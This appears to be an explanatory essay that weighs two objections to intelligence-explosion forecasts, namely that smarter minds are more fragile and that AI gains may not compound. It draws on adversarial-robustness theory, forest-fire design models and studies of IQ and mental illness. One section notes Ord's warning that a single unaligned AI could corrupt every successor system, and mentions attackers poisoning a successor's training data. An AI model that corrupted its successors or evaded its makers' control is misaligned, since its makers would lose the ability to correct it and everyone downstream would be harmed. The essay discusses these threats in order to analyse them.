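# Is a more intelligent mind more fragile, and do gains in capability compound?

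## The two claims and how they can be tested

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design machines more capable than themselves, which then do the same. The statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and many later forecasts of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking) build on his argument. Critics have answered it in dozens of ways, and two of their answers would apply to any mind. The first is that a more capable mind is more fragile, in that bad inputs disrupt it more easily. The second is that an improvement to a mind need not be beneficial or lead to further improvements.

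Critics use the fragility claim to argue that intelligence limits itself, because the further a machine rises above the human level, the more likely it is that some error, trick or strange idea will disable it. They use the claim about improvement to argue that a runaway process would never start, or would soon stop. Both claims can be tested, at least in part. Researchers can disturb the inputs of a strong system and a weak one and compare how much worse each performs. They can also change a system and check whether the new version is better at making the next change. But "fragile" and "improvement" each cover several things that can occur separately, so testing one may reveal little about the others.

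### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026) states explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* what Good left implicit, that the process can repeat. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement and uses the term broadly. It covers cases where people still do almost all the work, where an AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing itself, and where the gains "quickly fizzle out". By this definition, recursive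 self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion.

The argument has gaps. Good's definition implies that the machine can design better machines than any person can, but not that it can design one better than itself. Even if it can, the gains might shrink from one generation to the next, so Good needs some assumption about how design ability grows with intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied one, which he called the proportionality thesis. "Unquestionably" is therefore too strong. The claim about improvement is aimed at these gaps. The fragility claim is a different objection, since a machine might be able to design its successor under good conditions and still break down under ordinary ones.

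### Some basic terms

Most of the AI systems that can be used to test these claims are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, using examples or scored attempts, until the network does its task well. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. A language model is a network trained on a huge body of writing to predict text, after which it can answer questions or write computer code. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps.

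Capability means how well a system does on a stated range of tasks under normal conditions. Fragility means how much its performance falls when something disturbs its input, its training data or its surroundings; robustness is the opposite. A disturbance can be an accident, such as a misspelt question, or an adversarial input, which an opponent chooses to make the system fail. In the classic cases, researchers alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program gives it the wrong label. In adversarial training, developers create such attacks and train the system on them so that it learns to withstand them.

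### Who has made the fragility claim

The fragility claim is hard to find in surveys of scepticism about AI risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts 35 named objections under six headings. One of the objections is "Self-Improvement is Impossible", but none is that smarter machines would be easier to upset. Another objection is nearly the opposite, that an AI as capable as the forecasts suppose would not make dumb mistakes.

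*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) proposes an early related claim about people, that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The reasoning is that if a simple change had made our ancestors cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have spread through natural selection already. The drawback could be something other than fragility, such as a larger appetite or a more dangerous birth, and what was a disadvantage to a hunter-gatherer may do no harm today. The reasoning also applies much less to machines, because they were not shaped by natural selection.

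A closer match is *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He said that, for all anyone knows, human-level intelligence "could be a tradeoff", and anything much smarter might be "crippled by existential despair" or spend its time in contemplation. He also asked whether something about very smart minds makes them vulnerable to religious conversion, with believers in AI risk as his example. This second suggestion does concern bad inputs, since a strong mind is taken over by an idea it encounters. But Cegłowski raised it as a question in a comic talk, without measurements. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a superintelligence may need no tradeoff, or only a very minor one, but their reply is no better supported than Cegłowski's suggestion of a tradeoff.

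Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote Richard Loosemore, who dismissed doomsday scenarios because they require an AI "so unstable" that it could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. They reply that a system which pursues the wrong goal well is extremely stable, and is dangerous for that reason. Loosemore's remark contradicts the fragility claim, though it can sound similar. If instability keeps a machine from becoming intelligent, then any highly intelligent machine must be fairly stable.

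Other writers have suggested that greater intelligence has drawbacks other than fragility. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay on a web forum, suggests that the human brain's noise and patchwork design are useful because distraction leads people to discoveries they were not looking for. A tidier mind would then be less inventive, which is a different defect from being easy to disrupt. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reported, based on a survey of expert judgements, that smarter entities tend to be less coherent. Incoherence also differs from fragility, since an incoherent mind can drift from its goal without being disturbed.

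In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, and even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. So they predict that odd failures will persist as capability grows, which is weaker than predicting that such failures will become more common.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image. They quote Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on ordinary pictures but are exposed as fake by unusual ones. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues later showed experimentally that the classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel side with the later work, pointing out that people fall for optical illusions and nobody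 takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. A single absurd mistake by a powerful system is therefore very weak evidence for the fragility claim. Testing the claim requires failure rates over many inputs, for systems of different capability that face the same disturbance.

### Four meanings of "more fragile"

Even with these rates, two people can disagree about which system is more fragile. For example, two hypothetical systems might take the same 100-question test twice, once with clean wording and once with misleading sentences mixed in.

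| | Clean score | Disturbed score | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| System B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

Relative loss is the drop in score divided by the clean score. A, the more capable system, is more fragile by that measure. B is more fragile when judged by the score under disturbance, where it ends up 20 points lower than A. Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A is the better choice for a noisy workplace because it still answers more questions correctly there. The losses are more useful for deciding how far to trust a clean test result, since A's clean score overstates its performance in that workplace by 30 points and B's by only 10. A capable system also has more points to lose, and a system that scores zero on the clean test cannot lose any, so a small loss alone does not show that a system is robust.

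"More fragile" can also mean easier to attack. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to find a wording that defeats A and 10 to find one that defeats B. A is the harder target, however badly it performs once an attack succeeds. Researchers often report a related figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. Both figures depend on what the attacker knows and on defences such as adversarial training, so they can change while capability stays the same.

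Finally, people may call a system fragile because its failures do more damage. Suppose a weak system fails on one task in 100, and each failure costs £10. A stronger system fails on only one task in 1,000, so its owners give it work where each failure costs £1,000. The average loss per task rises from 10 pence to £1. Fragility in this sense could well grow with capability, since people tend to give better systems more important work. But it depends as much on how owners use the system as on the system itself, and it does not support the idea that a smarter mind is easier to disrupt.

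### Three questions about improvement

The claim about improvement also conflates separate questions: whether a change is beneficial overall, whether it improves the ability to make further changes, and whether the chain of changes continues.

Whether a change is beneficial overall depends on how one weighs its gains against its losses. If an update raises a model's programming score from 70 to 80 but lowers its medical score from 60 to 50, a software company will consider it an improvement, but a hospital will not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no neutral way to combine such scores. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argue that for any formula that reduces this ability to one number, another formula is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They add that forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence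 need such a number, since a graph of that growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis. This is a fair objection to loose uses of the word "intelligence", but it weakens Good's argument less, because that argument can rely on a narrower quantity, skill at designing AI.

A change can be beneficial without improving the ability to make further changes. A chess program that becomes better at chess is no better at writing chess programs. Cegłowski made a similar point about brains in the Idle Words talk. He argued that a surgeon cannot find the part of the brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and become the greatest neurosurgeon in history by repeating the procedure, because brains are too interconnected. He thought AI might be too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that an AI has other routes to improvement. An AI also does not have to operate on itself, since it can help train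 a new system from scratch. Ord lists early cases in which AI has already helped to do this, including by writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Some changes therefore do improve the ability to make further changes, but how large the effect is remains an open question.

How far the chain goes depends on the size of the later gains. If the first improvement is worth 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total never exceeds 20, however many improvements follow. If each gain is as large as the last, progress is steady, and if each is larger, it accelerates. The forum essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues for the shrinking pattern. It compares intelligence to a searchlight that finds new discoveries, which lie farther and farther apart. For an explosion, each increase in brightness must extend the beam by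 more than the discoveries have moved apart, and the author sees no reason to assume that it would. Yampolskiy reports that a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2009 was also sceptical of an intelligence explosion. He himself argues that limits on intelligence offer no comfort if they lie well above the human level.

Yampolskiy also quotes the professional sceptic Michael Shermer, who said that doomsday scenarios involve a long series of if-then steps and that a failure at any step would stop them. If ten steps each have an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all ten succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. But this calculation applies only if every failure is final. A developer whose new version turns out worse can usually keep the old one and try something else. A chain of improvements can therefore survive many harmful changes,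 provided that someone can tell which ones are harmful.

### How fragility could interrupt a chain of improvements

Neither claim implies the other. If nobody is trying to mislead it, a machine that is easy to mislead might still design a better successor, which then designs a better one. A machine might also resist every attack but find no further improvements after its second. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't support the other unless something connects them.

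The two claims may be connected because a machine working on its successor receives inputs like any other machine. It might accept a faulty test result and keep a harmful change, or an opponent might slip corrupted examples into the successor's training data. Cegłowski raised a similar worry in the Idle Words talk. Code that experts have heavily audited and used for years can still hide crippling errors, and Cegłowski doubted that anyone could keep the most complex system ever built secure through thousands of rounds of self-modification.

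Fragility could stop the chain only if the score under disturbance fell from one generation to the next, though; a rising relative loss is not enough. Suppose that system B designs system A, and that all design work takes place under disturbance. The relative loss rises from 20 per cent for B to 33 per cent for A, but the disturbed score rises from 40 to 60, so A is better placed to design the next system than B was. The trouble would start if A's successor scored 95 on the clean test but 55 on the disturbed one, a decline that developers who looked only at clean scores would mistake for progress.

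A weakness might also pass from one AI system to its successors without stopping further improvement. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could give a single unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, the opportunity to corrupt every system that comes after it. But skill at AI research includes skill at adversarial training and other defences, so compounding improvement could also make each generation less fragile, if the people or machines in charge put some of their effort into those defences.

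## Three mathematical models of performance and fragility

The definitions of capability and fragility leave open whether one must rise with the other. We can use a mathematical model to answer this for an imaginary system whose rules are fully known, but the answer differs among three well-known models. In a model of classification, the most accurate program has almost no defense against an attacker. In a model of a forest, firebreaks suited to the expected fires leave the forest exposed to unexpected ones. In a model of fitting a function to data, only large systems can avoid being fragile.

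### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, imagine a program that sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of numbers, or features. The first feature equals the correct label 95 per cent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are 10,000 other features, each following a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the correct label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. Each of these has the right sign only about 51 per cent of the time, so it is almost useless on its own.

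Together, however, the 10,000 independent features are very reliable. Their average still has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the right sign about 99.9 per cent of the time. A program that uses the average is almost five percentage points more accurate than one that uses only the first feature.

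An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03 to −0.03 by shifting each weak feature the full amount towards the wrong label. The mean is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.1 per cent. The program that uses only the first feature is still 95 per cent accurate, because a shift of 0.06 turns a 1 into 0.94 and doesn't change its sign. The attacker would need a shift of more than 1 to do that.

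Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this problem, even with unlimited training data. If a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most pδ/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the first feature. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, and one that is 96 per cent accurate can reach at most 76 per cent.

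The factor of 19 comes from the 5 per cent of clean inputs on which the first feature is wrong. To do better than 95 per cent, a program must follow the weak features on some of these. But the attack reverses the weak features, so the 95 per cent of inputs on which the first feature is correct become indistinguishable from the clean inputs on which it is wrong. The attacked group is 19 times as large. If the program follows the weak features 80 per cent of the time when they disagree with the first feature, it gains 4 points on clean inputs and loses 76 under attack.

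Ordinary training leads to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear classifier is more than 99 per cent accurate on clean inputs and less than 1 per cent accurate under attack. Adversarial training makes it ignore the weak features and score 95 per cent on both clean and attacked inputs. In this model the fragility claim holds in a strong form, because the classifier with the higher clean accuracy has both the greater relative loss and the lower accuracy under attack.

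The trade-off is milder on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 92.2 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and zero under attack, while adversarial training gave 79.6 per cent on clean pictures and 41.9 per cent under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training against a weak attack raised accuracy under attack from 29 to 95 per cent without lowering accuracy on clean pictures. Adversarial training can even improve accuracy on clean pictures when training examples are scarce.

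*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and reports that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to one of its fitted curves, the change to a picture needed to fool a model shrinks by about two-thirds as the model's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. This is closer to a direct test of the fragility claim, but it covers only image classifiers from one period.

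### Firebreaks for the expected fires

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, describes a kind of fragility that, unlike the kind in the classification model, needs no opponent. Its model is a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees after the spark. If trees are planted at random, the yield rises with planting density up to a critical point, after which most trees form one connected mass and the yield falls towards zero.

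A designer can do much better. Carlson and Doyle made sparks most likely near one corner of a 32 by 32 grid, and had a computer plant trees one at a time, always where the next tree would add most to the expected yield. This produced a dense forest of compact patches separated by firebreaks, which were lines of empty cells, with a yield above 0.9. The firebreaks were closer together where sparks were more likely.

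Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) calculated in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that, in two dimensions, the best area for a patch is proportional to the local frequency of sparks raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should be 100 times larger.

A made-up example shows what happens when the forecast is wrong. Suppose sparks are expected 1,000 times as often in the eastern half of a forest as in the western half. If each eastern patch covers 0.1 per cent of the whole forest, each western patch should cover 10 per cent. The table compares this design with an even grid of patches that uses the same total length of firebreak.

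| Average share of the forest burnt by one spark | Sparks fall as expected | Sparks fall evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Firebreaks placed for the expected sparks | 0.11% | 5.05% |
| Firebreaks in an even grid | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The tailored design loses a third as much as the even grid if the forecast is right, but about 15 times as much if it is wrong. Carlson and Doyle report a similar sensitivity in their model: when sparks fall evenly on a forest designed for uneven ones, large fires become more common than small ones. A construction mistake can also increase losses, since a single tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. Small changes like these don't affect the pattern of fires in a random forest, but a random forest has a much lower yield.

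Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system, including forests. But they see the same combination of strengths and weaknesses elsewhere. A computer network can survive the loss of a router but is very sensitive to software bugs, and an organism can cope with many hardships but not with a change to one crucial gene. Natural selection might have fitted human brains to past conditions in a similar way. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports a related trade-off in large networks with linear dynamics. The networks that respond most efficiently to signals are also sensitive to changes in the strengths of their connections.

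The forest model is weaker evidence for the fragility claim than it may seem, because the designed forest is more specialised than the random one, whereas capability usually means doing well across a range of tasks. A forester who prepares for many patterns of sparks is more capable in that sense and less exposed to surprises.

### Size as a condition of robustness

The forest and the classifier both become fragile as they improve, but in the last model a system can become more robust as it grows. Solving n equations generally takes n unknowns, so a model with n parameters can usually fit n data points exactly. Neural networks often have far more parameters than that. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) partly explains why by showing that a smooth fit takes about n times d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of each input, such as the number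 of pixels in a picture.

The measure of smoothness here is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If the constant is 2, moving the input by one unit changes the output by at most two units. A function with a small constant is robust, because a slight disturbance to its input cannot change its output much.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The function belongs to a family with p parameters of limited size, and small changes in those parameters change the function only slightly. The inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them; points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are an example. Finally, the labels contain random noise with average variance σ², and the function fits the training points so closely that its average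 squared error is below σ² by at least ε. In other words, it has partly memorised the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such function has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

The MNIST training set, for example, has 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The square root is √784, or 28, for a network with 60,000 parameters and about 1 for a network with 47 million. The smaller network's minimum sensitivity is therefore about 28 times the larger one's for an equally close fit. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the minimum.

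The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. The function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it cannot be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. The chance that it fits all n points is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. For N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times that bound. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, so it is likely to contain a good fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives a lower bound of about √(nd/p).

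Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million. Images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of between 15 and 150, which gives a requirement of about 1 million to 10 million parameters. The networks with the best accuracy under attack fall within this range, though the jump came well below it. Only about 60,000 parameters would be enough by simple equation-counting. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the law concerns the fit to training data while the experiments measured accuracy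 on new pictures.

A large network is not automatically robust, because the law sets only a minimum for sensitivity. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters exists for suitable data by building a function with a gentle bump at each training point, but ordinary training may not find such a function. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which stay sensitive at every size in the setting they studied. The law also doesn't apply to a network if its developers stop training before it starts to fit the noise.

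### Which assumptions decide the answer

In the classification model, the trade-off depends on the weak features' mean (0.03) being smaller than the attacker's shift (0.06). If the mean were 0.09, the average of these features would be almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs and still right 99.9 per cent of the time after the shift. Better evidence would then have made the program both more accurate and more robust. Greater accuracy reduces robustness only when it comes from evidence that an attacker can overturn. Some tasks contain no such conflict. In Go, for example, a perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit.

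The forest is fragile because the forester has a limited amount of firebreak and seeks only the highest average yield under one forecast. Newman and colleagues changed that aim so that large losses counted disproportionately. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 for a cautious forester and to 0.888 for a very cautious one, while large fires became much rarer. They conjecture that such a forest would also be less vulnerable to sparks in unexpected places, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this.

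Fires also destroy a smaller share of a larger forest. If the grid becomes 1,000 times as wide and the firebreaks stay one cell across, each patch covers a hundredth of its former share of the forest, by Newman and colleagues' formula. The 5.05 per cent loss in the example would fall to about 0.05 per cent. The tailored design would still do worse than an even grid if sparks fell in a pattern it wasn't designed for, but the damage would hardly matter.

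In Bubeck and Sellke's law, whether the minimum sensitivity rises or falls depends on what stays fixed. It falls if a network grows while its data stay the same, and it doubles if the network stays the same size but has to fit four times as many noisy points. Fitting the noise more closely also raises it. The law therefore has its own trade-off, between close fit and low sensitivity, which larger networks can avoid.

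Later work has changed how widely the law applies. Peter shows that it still holds for some inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, provided that the network is not too large for the amount of data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry condition, but Peter explains that the bound for general bounded data then loses the factor d and requires only about n parameters for a smooth fit. The case for very large networks thus depends on how real data are spread out, which is hard to check.

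Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) make the strongest challenge to the accuracy trade-off in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In four standard collections of pictures, they found that the distance between pictures of different classes was at least three times the size of the changes attackers usually make, except for a few duplicated or very noisy pictures. In CIFAR-10, the closest test and training pictures of different classes were 0.220 apart, while the usual attack size is 0.031. If classes are at least 2r apart, a program that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r. This argument doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' imaginary classes, because those classes overlap.

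However, the nearest-class program requires the location of every picture in each class, including pictures that nobody has collected, and existing training methods do not provide this. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.8 to 83.5 per cent, and accuracy under attack was only 43.5 per cent. They attribute this to the training methods, which produce networks that fit the training pictures far better than new ones. They improved several results by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

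Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, also find that robustness can in principle require little loss of accuracy. They allow classifiers of any shape and compare the boundary that best separates two classes with the one that best withstands shifts of size ε. The distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the original boundary is smooth enough. Morris and colleagues contrast this with results for simple classifiers and include Tsipras and colleagues' theorem among them, but that theorem covers complex classifiers too. The new result doesn't apply to the theorem because it assumes that the data vary continuously, while the first feature in Tsipras and colleagues' model is always either +1 or −1.

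The trade-off persists in practice. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or similar design. Across four combinations of image dataset and attack, the adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

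But this compares two ways of training with the same technology, and the technology has since improved. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection scores 93.6 per cent on clean pictures and 75.3 per cent under attack, compared with 79.6 and 41.9 per cent for the model that Tsipras and colleagues trained in 2018 against attacks of the same size. It even beats their ordinary model on clean pictures, though it is still 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model.

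## Human intelligence, mental illness and stubborn error

Psychologists have tested people's intelligence for more than a century, and researchers in several countries can match the scores with decades of medical records. These records cover far more minds than any experiment on machines, but the evidence is less direct because most of the studies count diagnoses of mental disorders. Diagnoses depend on what people have been through as well as on how easily it upsets them, and researchers don't subject more and less intelligent people to the same hardship to see who copes worse.

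### The Mensa survey

The best-known evidence that intelligence makes people fragile comes from Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on an approved intelligence test. Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa about disorders that a medical professional had diagnosed and those they only suspected. Counting only diagnoses, 26.8 per cent reported a mood disorder such as depression, against a national average of 9.5 per cent. The figures were 20.0 and 10.9 per cent for anxiety disorders, and 7.4 and 4.1 per cent for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Allergies, asthma and autoimmune diseases were also more common than average. Scientific American's *Bad News for the Highly Intelligent* brought the results to a wider public.

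Karpinski and colleagues explain these results with a theory much like the fragility claim. They propose that a highly intelligent brain reacts more strongly to its surroundings, so that a clothing tag or an everyday noise can become painful, and that the constant stress upsets mood and the immune system. The survey did not measure how members reacted to noises or clothing tags, so it did not test this theory directly.

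A survey that recruits through a society can find high rates of mental illness even if intelligence and mental illness are unrelated. Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health*, point out that children often take an intelligence test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 highly intelligent people have a mood disorder, about the same share as in the general population. If 6 per cent of those 1,000 join the society, but only 2 per cent of the other 9,000 do, the society gains 60 members with a disorder and 180 without one. A quarter of its members then have a mood disorder, close to the rate in the survey. At most a quarter of the invited members responded, and those with a disorder may have been keener to answer questions about it.

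The national averages are also a problem. The depression rate, 6.7 per cent, covers people who had an episode within a single year. The survey asked members about current conditions, but some may have listed a diagnosis from long ago. For Asperger's syndrome, Karpinski and colleagues used a national rate of 0.026 per cent, which implies about one case among the 3,715 members surveyed. They found 41, a rate 42 times as high. For the whole autism spectrum, which includes Asperger's, they used a national rate of 1 per cent, and the members' rate was only 1.2 times as high.

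### Studies of whole populations

Karpinski and colleagues argue that many studies with the opposite result look only one standard deviation (15 IQ points) above and below the average, and so miss problems that begin in the top 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues studied this group using UK Biobank, a health study whose volunteers were aged 40 to 69 when they joined. They compared 16,137 people who scored more than two standard deviations above the UK average with 236,273 who scored within two standard deviations of it. Nobody needed a high score to join UK Biobank, so the comparison avoids the main problem with recruiting participants from Mensa.

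The high-scoring group had 31 per cent lower odds of general anxiety and 33 per cent lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference in any other mental disorder, including depression. They did find a weaker form of one part of the Mensa result. The high-scoring group had 13 per cent higher odds of having some kind of allergy, although asthma and hay fever were less common. The volunteers were healthier than the general population, and too few had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or anorexia for a reliable comparison.

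But intelligent people also had fewer bad experiences, so their lower rate of disorders does not show that they are more robust. Their odds of having suffered childhood abuse were 38 per cent lower, and their odds of severe stress in adulthood were 31 per cent lower. These differences are about as large as the difference in post-traumatic stress disorder and could account for much of it. A proper test of fragility would compare people who had been through the same trauma.

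*Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) covers 272,351 Norwegian men who took the army's ability tests at about 18. Attendance was compulsory, so the study did not rely on volunteers. In the lowest of nine ability bands, 30 per cent of the men were diagnosed with a mental disorder in primary care between the ages of 36 and 40, compared with 10 per cent in the highest band. The researchers found no clear sign of a higher risk of any disorder in the highest band, which covers roughly the top 4 per cent.

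Each step up the nine bands, equal to 7.5 IQ points, was associated with 16 per cent lower odds of a disorder. Among brothers, the odds were 10 per cent lower per band, so family background seems to explain part of the link but not all of it. Nordmo and colleagues warn that higher-scoring men may be less likely to see a doctor, and that mental problems in adolescence could have affected later health and education. Neither possibility would do much to support the claim that more intelligent minds are more fragile unless higher-scoring men had a great deal of undiagnosed illness.

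School records from Finland show the same general pattern in both sexes. Weckström, Elovainio and colleagues (2023), in *School achievement in adolescence and the risk of mental disorders*, followed 1,070,880 people from the end of compulsory school and estimated how many would receive a diagnosis in specialist care by age 38.

| School grades at 15 or 16 | Any mental disorder | Bipolar disorder | Eating disorder |
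|---|---|---|---|
| At least two standard deviations below average | 39.6% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Within one standard deviation of average | 20.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| At least two standard deviations above average | 15.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

Eating disorders were the only type that became more common as grades rose. This may have more to do with schooling than with intelligence, since grades also reflect diligence and ambition. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* (2021), a study of inherited genetic variants, reports an association between intelligence and anorexia that disappeared when education was adjusted for.

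### Bipolar disorder and top grades

The strongest evidence that high ability carries a risk concerns bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with periods of extreme elation or energy. MacCabe, Lambe and colleagues (2010), in *Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder*, followed 713,876 Swedish pupils for an average of nine and a half years. Pupils whose grades were more than two standard deviations above average entered hospital with the disorder at 3.79 times the rate of those with average grades. Pupils with the worst grades also had a higher rate, 1.86 times that of pupils with average grades.

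The first figure rests on only 12 cases among 9,427 top pupils, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1 to 6.8. The absolute risk was small: about 1 in 800 top pupils entered hospital with bipolar disorder during the study, compared with 1 in 2,900 average ones. MacCabe and colleagues considered whether early, mild mania might have helped some pupils do well in their exams. When they left out everyone who fell ill within three years of the exams, the ratio for top pupils dropped to 1.35. But that removed nearly a third of the cases, and the plausible range was then 0.43 to 4.28.

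Two larger studies give less support to the link. *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?* (Gale, Batty and colleagues, 2013) matched the army test scores of 1,049,607 Swedish men with an average of 22.6 years of hospital records. The risk of bipolar disorder fell steadily as intelligence rose. About a quarter of the men with bipolar disorder had no other psychiatric diagnosis, and the risk rose again at the top only for this form. Compared with men with average scores, the risk of this form was 24 per cent higher for men with the highest scores and 56 per cent higher for those with the lowest. In the Finnish data, which include outpatients, bipolar disorder simply became less common as grades improved.

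Genetic research suggests one way to reconcile these results. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders*, separated the inherited influences on fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from those on acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. Genetic risk for bipolar disorder was associated with weaker reasoning but slightly greater knowledge. This fits the Swedish school records, where an A in Swedish was more strongly linked to bipolar disorder than an A in physics, and the army records, where the rise among top scorers appeared for verbal but not logical ability.

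In *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning*, Liao, Keser and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results in up to 7,764 British twins. They scored each twin's inherited risk of each disorder by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. At age 23, one standard deviation of extra risk for autism went with an ability score about 1.3 IQ points higher, while the same extra risk for ADHD went with a score about 1.9 points lower. The associations for bipolar disorder and anorexia were also positive, but some of the weaker results were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. *Splitting schizophrenia*, a 2026 genetic study, links lower IQ to schizophrenia but finds no significant link between IQ and bipolar disorder in its causal analysis. A few inherited risks may therefore accompany some kinds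 of ability, but the effects are far too small to support a general rule that more intelligent minds are more fragile.

### Misleading arguments

Misleading arguments are also bad inputs to a human mind. Cegłowski's suggestion that very smart people are vulnerable to religious conversion was about such arguments. Psychologists have studied a related weakness called myside bias, the tendency to look for evidence, judge it and test ideas in ways that favour one's existing opinions. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and concluded that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

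In one of Stanovich and West's experiments, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. When other students read the same facts about an American car, only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, were no less biased than those with lower scores.

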